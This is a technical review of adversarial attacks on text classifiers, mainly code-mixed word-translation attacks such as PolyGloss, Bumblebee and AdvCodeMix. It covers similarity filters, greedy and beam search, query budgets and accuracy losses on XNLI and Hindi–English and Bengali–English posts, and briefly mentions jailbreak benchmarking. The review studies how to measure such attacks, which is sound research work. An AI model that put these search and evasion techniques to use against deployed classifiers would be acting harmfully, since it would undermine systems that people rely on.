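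The formula treats replacements in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think their estimate therefore overstates how many attacks are valid, partly because readers grow less tolerant as changes add up. But the estimate could be too low if good replacements cluster in some texts, perhaps because those texts contain words with many close synonyms. The standard is also strict, because one poor replacement makes the whole text invalid even if the correct label is unchanged. The estimate is good evidence that these attacks rarely preserve the exact meaning, but it doesn't follow that 96–99% of the classifiers' "errors" were correct answers.

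### Which bad replacements get past the threshold

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word replacements that PWWS had made in 4,140 news items. Only about 20% of the new words were synonyms of the original word in the sense that the sentence used. Another 75% were synonyms of a different sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it". A program assigned the senses and probably got some wrong, but the gap is so large that it would take a great many mistakes to overturn the result.

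Using a synonym for the wrong sense of a word is the same problem as putting "banque" where a sentence needs "rive". Chiang and Lee tested how well the cosine similarity of word vectors separates right-sense synonyms from other replacements, using a measure on which perfect separation scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Cosine similarity scored 0.980 for antonyms but only 0.627 for wrong-sense synonyms, so a threshold on word similarity would probably be a poor substitute for PolyGloss's translation filter.

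Other grammatical forms of the same word scored 0.433, which is worse than guessing. The vector for "recommends" is closer to that for "recommend" than the vector for a real synonym such as "commend" is. Raising the threshold therefore favours wrong verb forms, and Chiang and Lee often found them in the output of Morris and colleagues' stricter attack. That attack's grammar checker had reported no new errors. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of about a thousand correct news items, the checker found about one error per item.

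Sentence vectors were no better at detecting changes in meaning. TextFooler and BAE compare only the changed word and the seven words on either side, so that a long text doesn't hide the change. Yet the similarity score was still roughly 0.80 or more after up to ten words were replaced with random common words. Replacing words with antonyms lowered the score about as much as replacing them with synonyms.

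When a replacement that changes the meaning passes the similarity check, the attack can count the similarity model's error as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an entailment pair with the premise "Two bearded men sit side by side". An attack changed the hypothesis from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier's answer changed from entailment to contradiction. The new answer is correct. But the Universal Sentence Encoder gave the two hypotheses a similarity of 0.93, so an attack with TextFooler's threshold would count the new answer as a classifier error.

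Morris measured how often similarity models miss a change in meaning by attacking them directly, replacing at least three words with antonyms while keeping the score above the threshold. Ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often at any given threshold, which he took as evidence that most reported classifier errors are real. However, he also took his synonyms from WordNet without regard to sense. If most of them had the wrong sense, as in PWWS, the similarity model was also wrong in some of the cases he counted as classifier errors.

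### Can an encoder judge mixed text?

A similarity threshold of 0.9 or 0.98 that suits English synonyms has no clear meaning for a sentence that is partly French or Chinese. The adjusted word vectors cover only English. An English sentence encoder usually splits an unfamiliar foreign word into fragments, and the resulting score may reflect the word's unfamiliarity more than its meaning. Filtering by such a score would reject many correct translations.

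A multilingual encoder covers the languages used, but it may share the classifier's weaknesses, especially if both come from the same pretrained model. If both handle Swahili words in English sentences poorly, the encoder may give a correct Swahili translation a low score, and the attack will then discard the kind of candidate that would have revealed the classifier's weakness. Conversely, a mistranslation will pass if it is a short word that barely affects the encoder's output.

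Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, provide recent evidence on how encoders handle mixed text. Their main subject is search, but one of their tests comes close to what a threshold requires. It uses pairs of English sentences that people have rated for similarity, and scores an encoder by how well its similarities agree with those ratings. The researchers had a language model mix another language into one sentence of each pair and ran the test again:

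| Encoder | English only | With Chinese | With Japanese | With German | With Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 (English) | 84.6 | 59.4 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 69.6 |
| Arctic-Embed-m-v2.0 (multilingual) | 76.0 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (multilingual) | 91.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

The English encoder lost 15 to 25 points and the best multilingual one lost 4 to 6. The language model may have changed the meaning of some sentences while mixing languages, which could account for part of each loss. The team checked a sample of 50 rewritten search queries by hand.

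The searches showed the same pattern. Bilingual annotators wrote Chinese–English versions of one set of 49 queries about controversial topics, while the English documents stayed the same. The quality of the top ten results fell from 42.5 to 22.9 with e5-large-v2, and from 75.8 to 68.6 with the largest Qwen3 encoder. Unfamiliar vocabulary seems to explain much of the English encoder's drop. Giving it vectors for Chinese words, computed from the vectors of their English translations, recovered about two thirds of its average loss over four datasets.

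So a 2026 attack could use a much better encoder than the 2021 attacks had, but it would still need a new threshold. Agreement with human ratings depends mainly on whether an encoder ranks pairs correctly, and an encoder can keep the ranking while giving every mixed sentence a lower score. This seems to happen. On the same 49 queries, the distance between the average vectors of the original and mixed versions was 0.20 for the small Qwen3 encoder and 0.25 for e5-large-v2. If the vectors have length 1, as is usual, the similarity between a query and its mixed version can average at most 0.98 for Qwen3 and 0.97 for e5. As an illustration, a threshold of 0.98, which was set for a different encoder, would then reject many queries that bilingual annotators had mixed with care.

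Zeng and colleagues did not test whether an encoder and a classifier fail on the same sentences. They also left out transliteration, which the 2019 results for mBERT suggest is the harder case. The obvious way to set a threshold for mixed text is to repeat Morris and colleagues' procedure with bilingual readers for each encoder and language pair. That would be slow and expensive for two languages and hardly feasible for an attack that draws on 15.

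### An attack that had to be stopped from mixing languages

Text that mixes languages can also appear unintentionally. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a model to rewrite whole sentences so that a multilingual sentiment classifier would err. They taught Google's multilingual model mT5 to paraphrase, then trained it further with gradients from the classifier, which makes this a white-box attack. The training rewarded lower classifier confidence in the correct label and similarity to the original, as measured by a multilingual sentence encoder. It penalised text that a language detector no longer recognised as being in the original language.

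Without the language penalty, the generator often inserted foreign words. The German review "Super, hilft schnell" (great, helps quickly) became "Solch ein ayuda!", in which "ayuda" is Spanish for "help". In the French "Ces sachets sentent le plastique" (these bags smell of plastic), the generator replaced the verb with "gefühlt", which is German for "felt". The French verb "sentir" can mean both "to smell" and "to feel", so this is another wrong-sense translation. The multilingual similarity reward was still in place but didn't prevent these changes. Roth and colleagues give only examples and don't report how often this happened, but these suggest that mixing languages is an easy way to mislead such a classifier unless it is penalized.

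For the final evaluation, they accepted a rewritten text only if its similarity was at least 0.6. They chose this number because ordinary paraphrases, written before any training to deceive, scored around 0.65. This avoids the cost of human ratings, but it assumes that a text that scores like a paraphrase is one. Their own examples cast doubt on that. These are three altered versions of the review "I love that it keeps the wine cold":

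| Altered version | Similarity |
|---|---|
| I not love that it keeps the wine cold | 0.96 |
| I doubt that it keeps the wine cold | 0.92 |
| In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold! | 0.82 |

The first two came from older attacks that Roth and colleagues adapted for comparison, and both reverse the opinion. The third came from their own generator and is the only one still mildly positive, but it has the lowest score, so no threshold could keep it and reject the other two. The scores come from BERTScore, which matches individual words between the two texts by comparing their vectors in context, so it gives higher scores to texts that share most of their words. In 2020, Morris found that BERTScore was a worse filter than the Universal Sentence Encoder in all nine of his comparisons.

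### AdvCodeMix: a threshold that nobody measured

*AdvCodeMix* defines an adversarial example much as Jin and colleagues did, requiring a similarity of at least ε, but its experiments never compute cosine similarity. It claims that no existing model could produce vectors for code-mixed sentences. This claim is too strong, since mBERT, one of the classifiers it attacks, turns any such sentence into vectors. However, the later results on encoders give some reason to doubt that those vectors would have been good enough to judge meaning.

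Volunteers rated the altered sentences instead, on a scale from 0 (most similar to the original) to 4 (least similar). The attack could change the two, four or eight most important words. The Hindi–English sentences average 12 words and the Bengali–English ones 15, so the eight-word limit covers 67% and 53% of an average sentence. For mBERT on the Hindi–English data, the results were:

| Words the attack may change | Share of an average sentence | Attack success rate | Average rating |
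|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 27% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 33% | 40% | 0.92 |
| 8 | 67% | 50% | 1.04 |

An average rating near 1 is surprisingly good when as much as two thirds of a sentence has been changed. This may be partly because most of the changes are respellings, which a reader can often undo. But the volunteers also rated similarity, and Morris and colleagues consider that kind of question too lenient.

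Individual ratings vary in ways that are hard to explain. In one Bengali–English sentence, the attack changed seven of 13 words and produced "vai eit hobe n vai tmio jaaao vai pzzz vai vipodeeee p0re xbo". It got a rating of 0.2, meaning almost identical to the original, while another sentence with eight of 14 words changed got 3.125. The 0.2 seems far too low, particularly since the attack changed "na", the Bengali for "not", to "n".

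The attack did not always stay within the limit. In one printed output, where the limit was two words, six of the 13 words were changed. Four of the six are the same word, "vai", which the program seems to have replaced wherever it occurred. Even if "vai" counts once, the attack changed three different words.

### A possible lost negation

One short word can matter a lot, as Tan and Joty's first sample from Bumblebee shows. XLM-R correctly predicted contradiction for the premise "The girl that can help me is all the way across town" and the hypothesis "There is no one who can help me". After Bumblebee replaced the first word of the premise with the Turkish "olan" and the first three words of the hypothesis with Arabic, XLM-R predicted entailment.

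The Arabic appears to be the single word يوجد, which means "there is". "There is no" would normally be لا يوجد, where لا is the negation. If لا is missing from the attack's output, the altered hypothesis means that there is someone who can help. The premise includes a girl who can, so entailment would be the right answer and XLM-R would have made no error. But لا could also have been lost when someone typeset or copied the Arabic into an English table, so someone would need to check the original output before counting this case against the attack.

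Neither kind of limit would reliably have caught such a mistake. Sentences with reversed meanings have received similarity scores of 0.93 and 0.96, which suggests that a missing negation could pass a typical threshold. A 20% perturbation limit on the pair would also have allowed the changes, because they affect four of its 20 English words.

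## How are words chosen, and what happens when a candidate fails?

Translation filters and similarity thresholds determine which altered sentences an attack may use. The attack must then find one that changes the classifier's answer, and each attempt takes one query, meaning one text submitted to the classifier. AdvCodeMix uses some of its queries to find the most important words, while PolyGloss and Bumblebee go through the sentence from beginning to end. An attacker can also draw combinations of replacements at random and draw again when one fails. Random drawing needs less information from the classifier, but it makes success rates harder to compare.

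### AdvCodeMix's importance score

To score a word, *AdvCodeMix* replaces it with a marker for an unknown word and measures how the class probabilities change. Let V_x(y) be the probability of the correct label y for the original text x, and V_{x∖w}(y) its probability after masking the word w. If ŷ is the class that the classifier predicts after the masking, the score is

$$S_w = \begin{cases} V_x(y) - V_{x \setminus w}(y) & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \\ \big(V_x(y) - V_{x \setminus w}(y)\big) + \big(V_{x \setminus w}(\hat{y}) - V_x(\hat{y})\big) & \text{if } \hat{y} \neq y \end{cases}$$

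Suppose a classifier rates a film review negative with probability 0.92 and positive with probability 0.08. Masking "terrible" changes these to 0.35 and 0.65. The prediction is now positive, so the second line applies and the score is 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14. Masking "the" lowers the negative probability only to 0.90, so "the" scores 0.02.

With two classes, the extra term never changes the ranking, because a word that changes the prediction always lowers the probability of the correct label more than a word that doesn't. It can change the ranking with three classes, such as the negative, neutral and positive labels in AdvCodeMix's data. Suppose the correct label is neutral, and the classifier gives neutral a probability of 0.50 and positive 0.30. Masking one word lowers neutral to 0.36 but leaves it the most probable class, for a score of 0.14. Masking another lowers neutral only to 0.42 but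 raises positive to 0.45, for a score of 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23. The second word ranks higher even though masking it lowered the probability of the correct label less.

The score measures how much the classifier relies on a word, not how badly it handles the word's translation. With French as the embedded language, "terrible" might rank first, but the French word has the same spelling, so the replacement would do nothing. PWWS, one of the English synonym attacks, partly avoids this problem by multiplying the effect of masking a word by the largest effect of any of its replacements, which requires more queries. The benchmark *Searching for a Search Method* tested both kinds of ranking against BERT on short film reviews, with replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into smaller units. PWWS's ranking raised the success rate from 53.6% to 73.6% and the average number of queries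 from 58 to 205.

### The greedy loop

AdvCodeMix works through the k highest-scoring words in order. For each word, it tries a phonetic respelling, then a repeated letter, then a translation, querying the classifier after each one. It stops as soon as the label changes. If all three fail, it keeps the most damaging one and moves on to the next word. This is a greedy search because it takes the best option at each step and never revises an earlier choice.

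With k = 2, and "boring" as the second most important word in the invented review, a run might look like this:

| Word | Alteration | Probability of negative |
|---|---|---|
| (original text) | none | 0.92 |
| terrible | respelling | 0.85 |
| terrible | repeated letter | 0.90 |
| terrible | translation | 0.61 |
| boring | respelling | 0.48 |

The loop keeps the translation of "terrible". Respelling "boring" then makes positive the more probable class, so the attack succeeds and never translates "boring".

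For a sentence of n words, the loop needs at most about 1 + n + 3k queries: one for the original, n for the ranking and three for each of the k chosen words. A 12-word sentence therefore needs up to about 19 queries with k = 2, 12 of them for the ranking, and 37 with k = 8. Against mBERT, the attack took 0.8 seconds per Hindi–English sentence with k = 2 and just under two seconds with k = 8. *AdvCodeMix* attributes this speed to using lookup tables where other attacks run a second model or a similarity calculation, so some of the speed comes from leaving out a check on meaning.

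Another weakness of the published steps is that the loop keeps the best of the three alterations even if all three make the classifier more confident in the correct label. In that case, leaving the word alone would be better for both the attack and the reader.

### Beam search without a ranking

PolyGloss and Bumblebee use beam search, working from the first word to the last without ranking words by importance. The search starts with the original sentence. At each position, it generates candidates from the versions it has kept, computes the model's loss for each, and keeps those with the highest loss, up to a fixed number called the beam width. With a beam width of one, this is also a greedy search.

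Tan and Joty give the number of queries as

$$O(|B|\,|C|\,|L|\,|S|)$$

where |B| is the beam width, |C| the number of candidates per language at each position, |L| the number of embedded languages and |S| the length of the sentence. The nine-word hypothesis from XNLI, with one candidate in each of 14 languages and a beam width of one, needs about 126 queries, while the number of possible versions is about 38 billion.

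However, a narrow beam can discard the start of the best solution. Suppose that a French replacement for the first word gives a loss of 0.5 and a Turkish one gives 0.4. With a width of one, the search keeps only the French version. If the highest loss it can reach from there is 1.2, but the Turkish version could have led to 2.0, the search misses the better result. A search with a width of two would have found it.

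The published steps also continue to the end of the sentence after the label has changed, because the aim is the highest loss. AdvCodeMix stops as soon as the label changes, so it will tend to change fewer words. Either approach is fine for testing worst-case accuracy, but stopping early is better for someone who wants a readable post.

### A wider beam or more languages?

Tan and Joty tested whether Bumblebee gains more from a wider beam or from more languages. They started with a beam width of one and Swahili as the only embedded language, then increased either the beam width or the number of languages while holding the other at one. They added French, then Spanish. They measured the success rate as the relative fall in accuracy.

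| Value of the variable | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam width | 48.52% | 48.95% | 49.67% |
| Number of embedded languages | 48.52% | 69.09% | 75.73% |

By the formula above, tripling either the beam width or the number of languages triples the maximum number of queries. Tripling the beam width added about one point to the success rate, while adding two more languages added 27. The extra languages seem to have helped by providing more candidates at each position. They were not especially hard for the model, as French and Spanish each did less damage alone than Swahili did. With one language, a position may have only a single candidate, which leaves a wider beam little to explore.

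The test used only one set of languages, added in one order, so beam width might matter more with 14 languages. Adding languages can also make the text harder to read, which the success rate doesn't measure. A person may need to know English, Swahili, French and Spanish to read the strongest version in the test.

English synonym attacks behave similarly. On short film reviews, widening the beam from one to eight raised the success rate against BERT from 20.6% to 21.8% when the replacements came from word vectors. Keeping the beam width at one but taking replacements from HowNet raised the rate to 78.6%. The HowNet attack also had no threshold on word similarity, so some of that gain may come from worse replacements. For this reason, *Searching for a Search Method* argues that researchers should compare search methods only on the same set of permitted texts.

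### When is a ranking worth its queries?

The same benchmark compared ways of ordering the words, and the best one depends on the length of the text. These results are for attacks on BERT with HowNet replacements, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Entailment pairs (SNLI) | Business reviews (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 82.6%, 30 queries | 72.3%, 279 queries |
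| Words ranked by masking | 85.1%, 47 queries | 92.3%, 344 queries |
| Greedy, all words reconsidered at each step | 87.3%, 77 queries | 93.2%, 3,668 queries |
| Beam search, width 8 | 89.4%, 125 queries | 95.6%, 19,810 queries |

On the long reviews, ranking added 20 points over a random order and nearly matched the full greedy search with a tenth of the queries. The full greedy search and this kind of beam search reconsider every word at every step, so the number of queries they need grows with the square of the text's length. On the short entailment pairs, ranking added only 2.5 points and used more queries than it saved. XNLI is also an entailment task with short texts, so Tan and Joty probably lost little by going through the sentence in order.

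Ranking words by importance matters more when an attack may change only a few of them, because it can't reach the important ones by changing every word. Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, limited a synonym attack to three words and 20 queries per text. On short film reviews, the attack lowered the accuracy of XLNet, another English language model, by up to 22.86 points when it chose the words by importance, and by 14.19 points when it chose them at random. In an entailment task, the drops were 56.40 and 43.86 points.

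An attacker can also rank words without querying the target. *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) trains a substitute model on similar texts, such as business reviews when the target classifies film reviews, and takes the importance scores from that model. On long film reviews, the average number of queries against BERT fell from 980.5 with TextFooler to 873.5, and the attack did slightly more damage. These reviews average 215 words, so dropping one masking query per word might have been expected to save about twice as many queries. The attack also had to change more words, 22 on average compared with 18.7, probably because the substitute's ranking was less accurate. On reviews averaging 20 words, it saved no queries. The same idea should work for a word-translation attack, although nobody appears to have tried it.

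### Drawing again after a failure

A candidate fails if it breaks a constraint, for example by falling below the similarity threshold, or if it satisfies every constraint but leaves the classifier's answer unchanged. The attacker can check constraints on their own computer, so rejecting a candidate that breaks one takes time but uses no queries to the classifier.

After either kind, the attacker can redraw several things. Suppose that "The boat drifted towards the banque" fails because "banque" is a financial bank:

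- A new translation would give "The boat drifted towards the berge".
- A new position would leave "bank" alone and give "The bateau drifted towards the bank".
- A new language would give "The boat drifted towards the Ufer", with the German word for a shore or riverbank.
- A new combination would discard all the replacements and start again from the original sentence.

The attack has to redraw combinations because there are too many to list. If each of M chosen words has c translations, there are c^M ways to replace all M words. If words may also stay unchanged, there are (c + 1)^M − 1 possible altered texts. With 14 translations per word, there are 2,744 ways to replace all the words when M is 3 and 537,824 when M is 5.

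The attack by Chauhan and colleagues shows how sampling works, though it uses English synonyms rather than translations. It chooses three important words with a model that the attacker trains on fewer than 10,000 examples. Each word has up to 25 synonyms, so there are at most 25³, or 15,625, full combinations. (The paper prints the formula with the base and exponent swapped, which would give 3²⁵, or about 847 billion.) The attack draws 600 combinations at random and keeps the 350 that its own language model finds most probable. It then ranks these by sentence similarity to the original and sends at most the top 20 to the target, leaving out any below a similarity threshold.

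This attack draws far more combinations than it needs and doesn't replace those that fail the checks. If only 12 pass, it submits 12. Because no candidate depends on the classifier's output for an earlier one, the attacker can submit them all at once, and Chauhan and colleagues measured attacks 9 to 12 times as fast as their baselines. The attack also needs only the predicted label, whereas AdvCodeMix's ranking needs class probabilities.

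No published word-translation attack on classifiers seems to draw a new translation after a failed similarity check. PolyGloss removes unsuitable translations before the search begins, Bumblebee accepts whatever the aligner finds, and AdvCodeMix doesn't measure similarity. *Lost In Translation* (2023) is a different kind of attack that replaces words with English synonyms and uses translation only to test them. It inserts a synonym, translates the sentence into Spanish and back, and checks that the result still misleads the classifier.

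The closest example of a redraw is the genetic algorithm in *Searching for a Search Method*, adapted from Alzantot and colleagues' attack on English text. It keeps a population of 60 altered versions of a text and repeatedly combines pairs of them. If a combined text breaks a constraint, the algorithm tries again up to 20 times, then uses one of the two parents unchanged. The original attack did not check combined texts against constraints like this. The results don't strongly support genetic search. It used more queries than beam search with a width of eight in 11 of 15 comparisons and had a higher success rate in only one.

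Adding a redraw to PolyGloss would be simple, but it might not help much. The filter usually leaves no second translation to draw, so the attack would have to change the language or the position instead. To redraw, Bumblebee would need several translations of the whole sentence, which a translation system can produce by choosing its words with some randomness. Those extra translations would probably be worse on average than the first, so a good similarity check would matter even more.

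### What repeated draws do to the success rate

If each draw succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K draws is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each draw has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds against the same classifier is 41% with five draws and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with 20. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), which is about prompts that get language models to comply with requests they should refuse, gives the example of a method that works 1% of the time on a single attempt but about 60% of the time when allowed 90 attempts.

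An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same text, so an attacker has to change the text for each new attempt. With a language model, the attacker can send the same prompt again and may get a different answer, because the answers vary at random.

The formula also holds only if every input is equally easy to attack, which is unrealistic. Suppose that each draw has a 20% chance of success on half of all sentences and no chance on the other half. The average is still 10% per draw. After 20 draws, the attack has succeeded on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the success rate is about 49% instead of the formula's 88%.

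Chauhan and colleagues' results against BERT show how large this effect can be. They report the average loss of accuracy per candidate and the loss when a text counts as misclassified if any of its candidates succeeds. The last column applies the formula to 20 independent draws with the same average:

| Data | Loss per candidate | Loss if any of up to 20 succeeds | Loss if draws were independent |
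|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 5.97 points | 23.55 points | about 68 points |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 21.07 points | 56.70 points | about 82 points |

On the film reviews, the actual figure is four times the loss per candidate but only about a third of what it would be if the candidates were independent. Some reviews are probably much harder to attack than others. The candidates for one review also resemble each other, since they replace the same three words and often share a synonym. Some reviews will also have had fewer than 20 candidates left after the threshold.

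More draws also give bad replacements more chances to pass the similarity check. If 5% of accepted candidates change the correct label, the chance of at least one among 20 independent draws is 64%. The search then selects these candidates, because a good classifier will change its answer when the correct label changes.

Chauhan and colleagues' data suggest that some of BERT's changed answers were right. Human judges gave 87% of a random sample of altered film reviews the original label. The remaining 13% is about twice the share of candidates that changed BERT's answer. Judges would disagree with some labels even on unaltered reviews, so this doesn't prove that BERT's new answers were right, but many of them could have been. One of the paper's showcase examples changes "This is so bad" to "This is so wicked", and the classifiers label it positive. "Wicked" is also slang for "excellent". In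 another, an American football player described as the game's "leading rusher" becomes its "leading shredder", and the classifiers decide, it seems correctly, that the sentence no longer answers the question of who the leading rusher was.

### Comparing attacks with different budgets

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. They give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. The same problem arises when one attack counts any success in 20 draws and another gets a single draw, and a larger sample would not fix it.

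A query budget, which caps the number of queries per text, removes part of the problem but can also change which attack looks best. Chauhan and colleagues tested attacks on short film reviews with a budget of 20 queries and at most three changed words. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy by 5.51 points, and their own attack lowered it by 23.55. Hossam and colleagues set no such limits in their experiments on a similar set of reviews, and TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy by 76 points, using about 182 queries on average. These reviews average 20 words, so if masking queries count towards a budget of 20, ranking the words can use up the budget before the first replacement.

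Although the attacks had equal query budgets, Chauhan and colleagues' attack also had labelled examples similar to the target's training data, which TextFooler doesn't need, and it scored up to 600 texts on the attacker's own models to choose 20 to submit. Its advantage is real for an attacker who has such data and pays for each query, but it is weaker evidence of which search is better in general.

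An attack's success rate for a given number of draws also depends on whether rejected candidates count toward that number. Suppose that draws are independent, a quarter of random translations pass the similarity check, and 10% of those that pass change the classifier's answer. An attack that stops after 20 draws will submit about five texts to the classifier and succeed about 40% of the time. An attack that redraws until 20 texts have passed will succeed about 88% of the time. Either attack could be described as using 20 draws, so a paper should report both the number of candidates generated and the number of queries made.

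Hossam and colleagues report the points of accuracy lost per query, which rose from 0.082 for TextFooler to 0.093 for their attack on long film reviews. This ratio can be misleading, because an attack that used one query and lowered accuracy by one point would score 1.0 and be almost useless. They also report queries per changed word, which an attack can improve by changing more words than it needs to.

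A curve of success rate against query budget is more informative. *Searching for a Search Method* plots these curves for English attacks, up to 3,000 queries for short texts and 20,000 for long ones. On both sets of reviews, the ranking methods did well within the first few queries, but the full greedy and beam searches later overtook them. On the entailment pairs, ranking did not help enough to justify the queries it used. There seem to be no comparable curves for word-translation attacks, and Tan and Joty's test of beam width and languages covers only three settings of each.

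## How much accuracy do classifiers lose?

In 2021, the strongest classifier that Tan and Joty tested got about 80% of XNLI items right without an attack and 8% under the Bumblebee attack. AdvCodeMix and the attacks on travel requests, also from 2021, did less damage on most measures, but those studies covered other tasks and used other metrics. Nobody seems to have repeated any of the three studies on the encoders of 2025 and 2026.

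### Bumblebee on XNLI

Tan and Joty attacked four classifiers, built on the multilingual encoders XLM-R large, XLM-R base, mBERT and Unicoder, which has as many parameters as XLM-R base. They trained each classifier on 392,702 English sentence pairs from MNLI and then attacked the English version of XNLI's 5,010 test pairs. Bumblebee could change both the premise and the hypothesis, using 14 embedded languages and a beam width of one.

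They also ran a random version, which samples from the same kind of candidates without looking for the most damaging ones, and averaged its results over five runs. These are the accuracies:

| Classifier | No attack | Random replacement | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85% | 75.04% | 8.18% |
| XLM-R base | 74.06% | 65.19% | 3.53% |
| mBERT | 65.66% | 59.17% | 4.45% |
| Unicoder | 73.69% | 65.55% | 3.61% |

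The random column better indicates how these classifiers handle an arbitrary mixture of languages. The Bumblebee column shows how rarely they withstand the worst mixture a search can find. The same classifier can do well in the first and badly in the second, because the search may try over a hundred versions of a short sentence and needs only one that fools the classifier.

The random version is also a partial check on the translations. If Bumblebee's phrases usually changed the meaning of a sentence, random replacement should have lowered accuracy much more than it did. But this is weak evidence about the sentences that the search selects. If one candidate in 50 were a bad mistranslation, a search for the highest loss would often find it, even though random replacement would seldom use it. The paper also does not appear to report what share of the words each version replaced, so some of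 the gap between the two columns could come from Bumblebee changing more words.

Guessing would score 33% on XNLI, whose three labels are equally common, but that is a misleading baseline for the 8% because an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels any altered version it tries. A classifier that guessed separately for each version would label all of five versions correctly only 0.4% of the time. A search with many attempts can therefore reduce even a mediocre classifier's accuracy to near zero.

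### The 89.75% success rate

The abstract of Tan and Joty's paper gives Bumblebee a success rate of 89.75% against XLM-R large. This is the relative fall in accuracy:

$$\frac{79.85 - 8.18}{79.85} \approx 0.8975$$

This figure would equal the share of correctly classified pairs that the classifiers get wrong after the attack if both accuracies were measured on the same texts and the attack never corrected an error. But the 79.85% is an average over all 15 XNLI languages, while every attack starts from an English pair. The classifiers learned the task in English and normally do best in that language.

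A classifier's accuracy in English can be much higher than its average across languages. A newer encoder, described in *mmBERT* (2025), scores 85.9% on XNLI in English and 77.7% on average over ten languages. Tan and Joty's results suggest a similar gap. XLM-R base averages 74.06% over the 15 languages, but the unattacked score in their English–French experiment is 81.32%, which seems to be the average for those two languages. If the classifier is at least as good in English as in French, its English score is at least 81.32%.

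Measuring from the English score instead of the 15-language average barely changes the success rate against XLM-R base, which rises from 95.2% to at least 95.7%. It makes a large difference for random replacement, where XLM-R base loses about 9 points from the 15-language average but at least 16 from an English score of 81.32%. XLM-R large loses 5 points according to the published figures, but the real loss is about 13 if its English score is 8 points above its average, as mmBERT's is. These classifiers were therefore probably worse at handling arbitrary mixtures of languages than a quick reading of the table suggests.

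### Bad translations or too few candidates?

Tan and Joty ran PolyGloss on 13 XNLI languages (English and 12 embedded languages), with and without the filter that screens out translations with the wrong sense. They then ran the filtered version on 31 languages.

| Classifier | Unfiltered, 13 languages | Filtered, 13 languages | Filtered, 31 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 6.06% | 28.28% | 8.76% |
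| XLM-R base | 2.17% | 12.27% | 3.57% |
| mBERT | 2.15% | 9.24% | 3.11% |
| Unicoder | 1.99% | 11.33% | 3.73% |

XLM-R large kept 28.28% accuracy with the filter, compared with 6.06% without it. One explanation is that many of the successful attacks without the filter translated the wrong sense of a word, so the classifier's supposed errors were reasonable answers to sentences whose meaning had changed. The other is that the filter left the attack with too few candidate translations.

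Tan and Joty argue that if the filter had weakened the attack mainly by removing bad translations, giving the filtered attack more languages should have made little difference. Instead, the accuracy of XLM-R large fell from 28.28% to 8.76%, a relative fall of 69%, so they conclude that the filter had probably weakened the attack by leaving it too few candidates.

The result shows that filtered translations can reduce accuracy nearly as much as unfiltered ones when there are enough of them. It is weaker evidence that wrong word senses caused none of the damage. For the 18 added languages, the filter relied on machine translations of the test set, so if the translation system chose the wrong sense of "bank", the filter would accept that same error. More languages also give the search more chances to find a mistranslation that the filter missed. Tan and Joty report no human labels for the altered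 pairs.

A more direct test would be to randomly discard candidates from the unfiltered attack until it had as many as the filtered one, using the same 13 languages. If XLM-R large's accuracy were then about 28%, having fewer candidates would explain the whole difference. If its accuracy were much lower, translations of the wrong sense of a word would probably explain the rest.

### One embedded language, and a few more

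The 8.18% figure comes from an attack that could mix 15 languages in one pair of sentences. Tan and Joty also attacked XLM-R base with smaller sets of languages that a real person might speak, such as English, German and French in Switzerland. The accuracy depended heavily on which languages they chose, but the ranges show the effect of their number:

| Embedded languages | Sets tested | Accuracy of XLM-R base |
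|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 36–56% |
| 2 | 9 | 24–44% |
| 3 | 4 | 24–30% |
| 4 | 2 | 13–28% |
| 14 | 1 | 3.5% |

The top row is the relevant one for a bilingual attacker. The median of its 19 results is 51%, about 30 points below the English score of at least 81% without an attack, but well above near-total failure. XLM-R large probably does better. When Hindi in its own script was the only embedded language, its accuracy under attack was 61%, compared with 49% for XLM-R base.

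Tan and Joty also attacked question answering, using XQuAD, a set of 1,190 questions about short passages. Bumblebee changed only the question. They scored answers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the predicted answer that belong to the correct one) and recall (the share of words in the correct answer that the model found). F1 fell from 75.6 to 35.3 for XLM-R large and from 68.9 to 18.0 for XLM-R base. The unattacked scores are again averages over several languages. These losses are also severe, but they can't be compared with the losses in XNLI accuracy because F1 gives partial credit to answers that overlap with the correct one.

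### AdvCodeMix on mixed social media text

*AdvCodeMix* attacked classifiers trained on mixed-language text to label posts as positive, negative or neutral. The Hindi–English data had 13,845 posts for training and 1,846 for testing, and the Bengali–English data had 3,206 for training and 943 for testing. The score is again F1, but here precision and recall are calculated from the labels of whole posts. The table compares mBERT with Bi-LSTM-CNN, an older kind of network that lacks mBERT's multilingual pretraining.

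| Classifier | Data | No attack | Up to 2 words | Up to 4 words | Up to 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Hindi–English | 0.892 | 0.720 | 0.581 | 0.482 |
| Bi-LSTM-CNN | Hindi–English | 0.880 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.285 |
| mBERT | Bengali–English | 0.913 | 0.837 | 0.701 | 0.516 |
| Bi-LSTM-CNN | Bengali–English | 0.897 | 0.715 | 0.483 | 0.330 |

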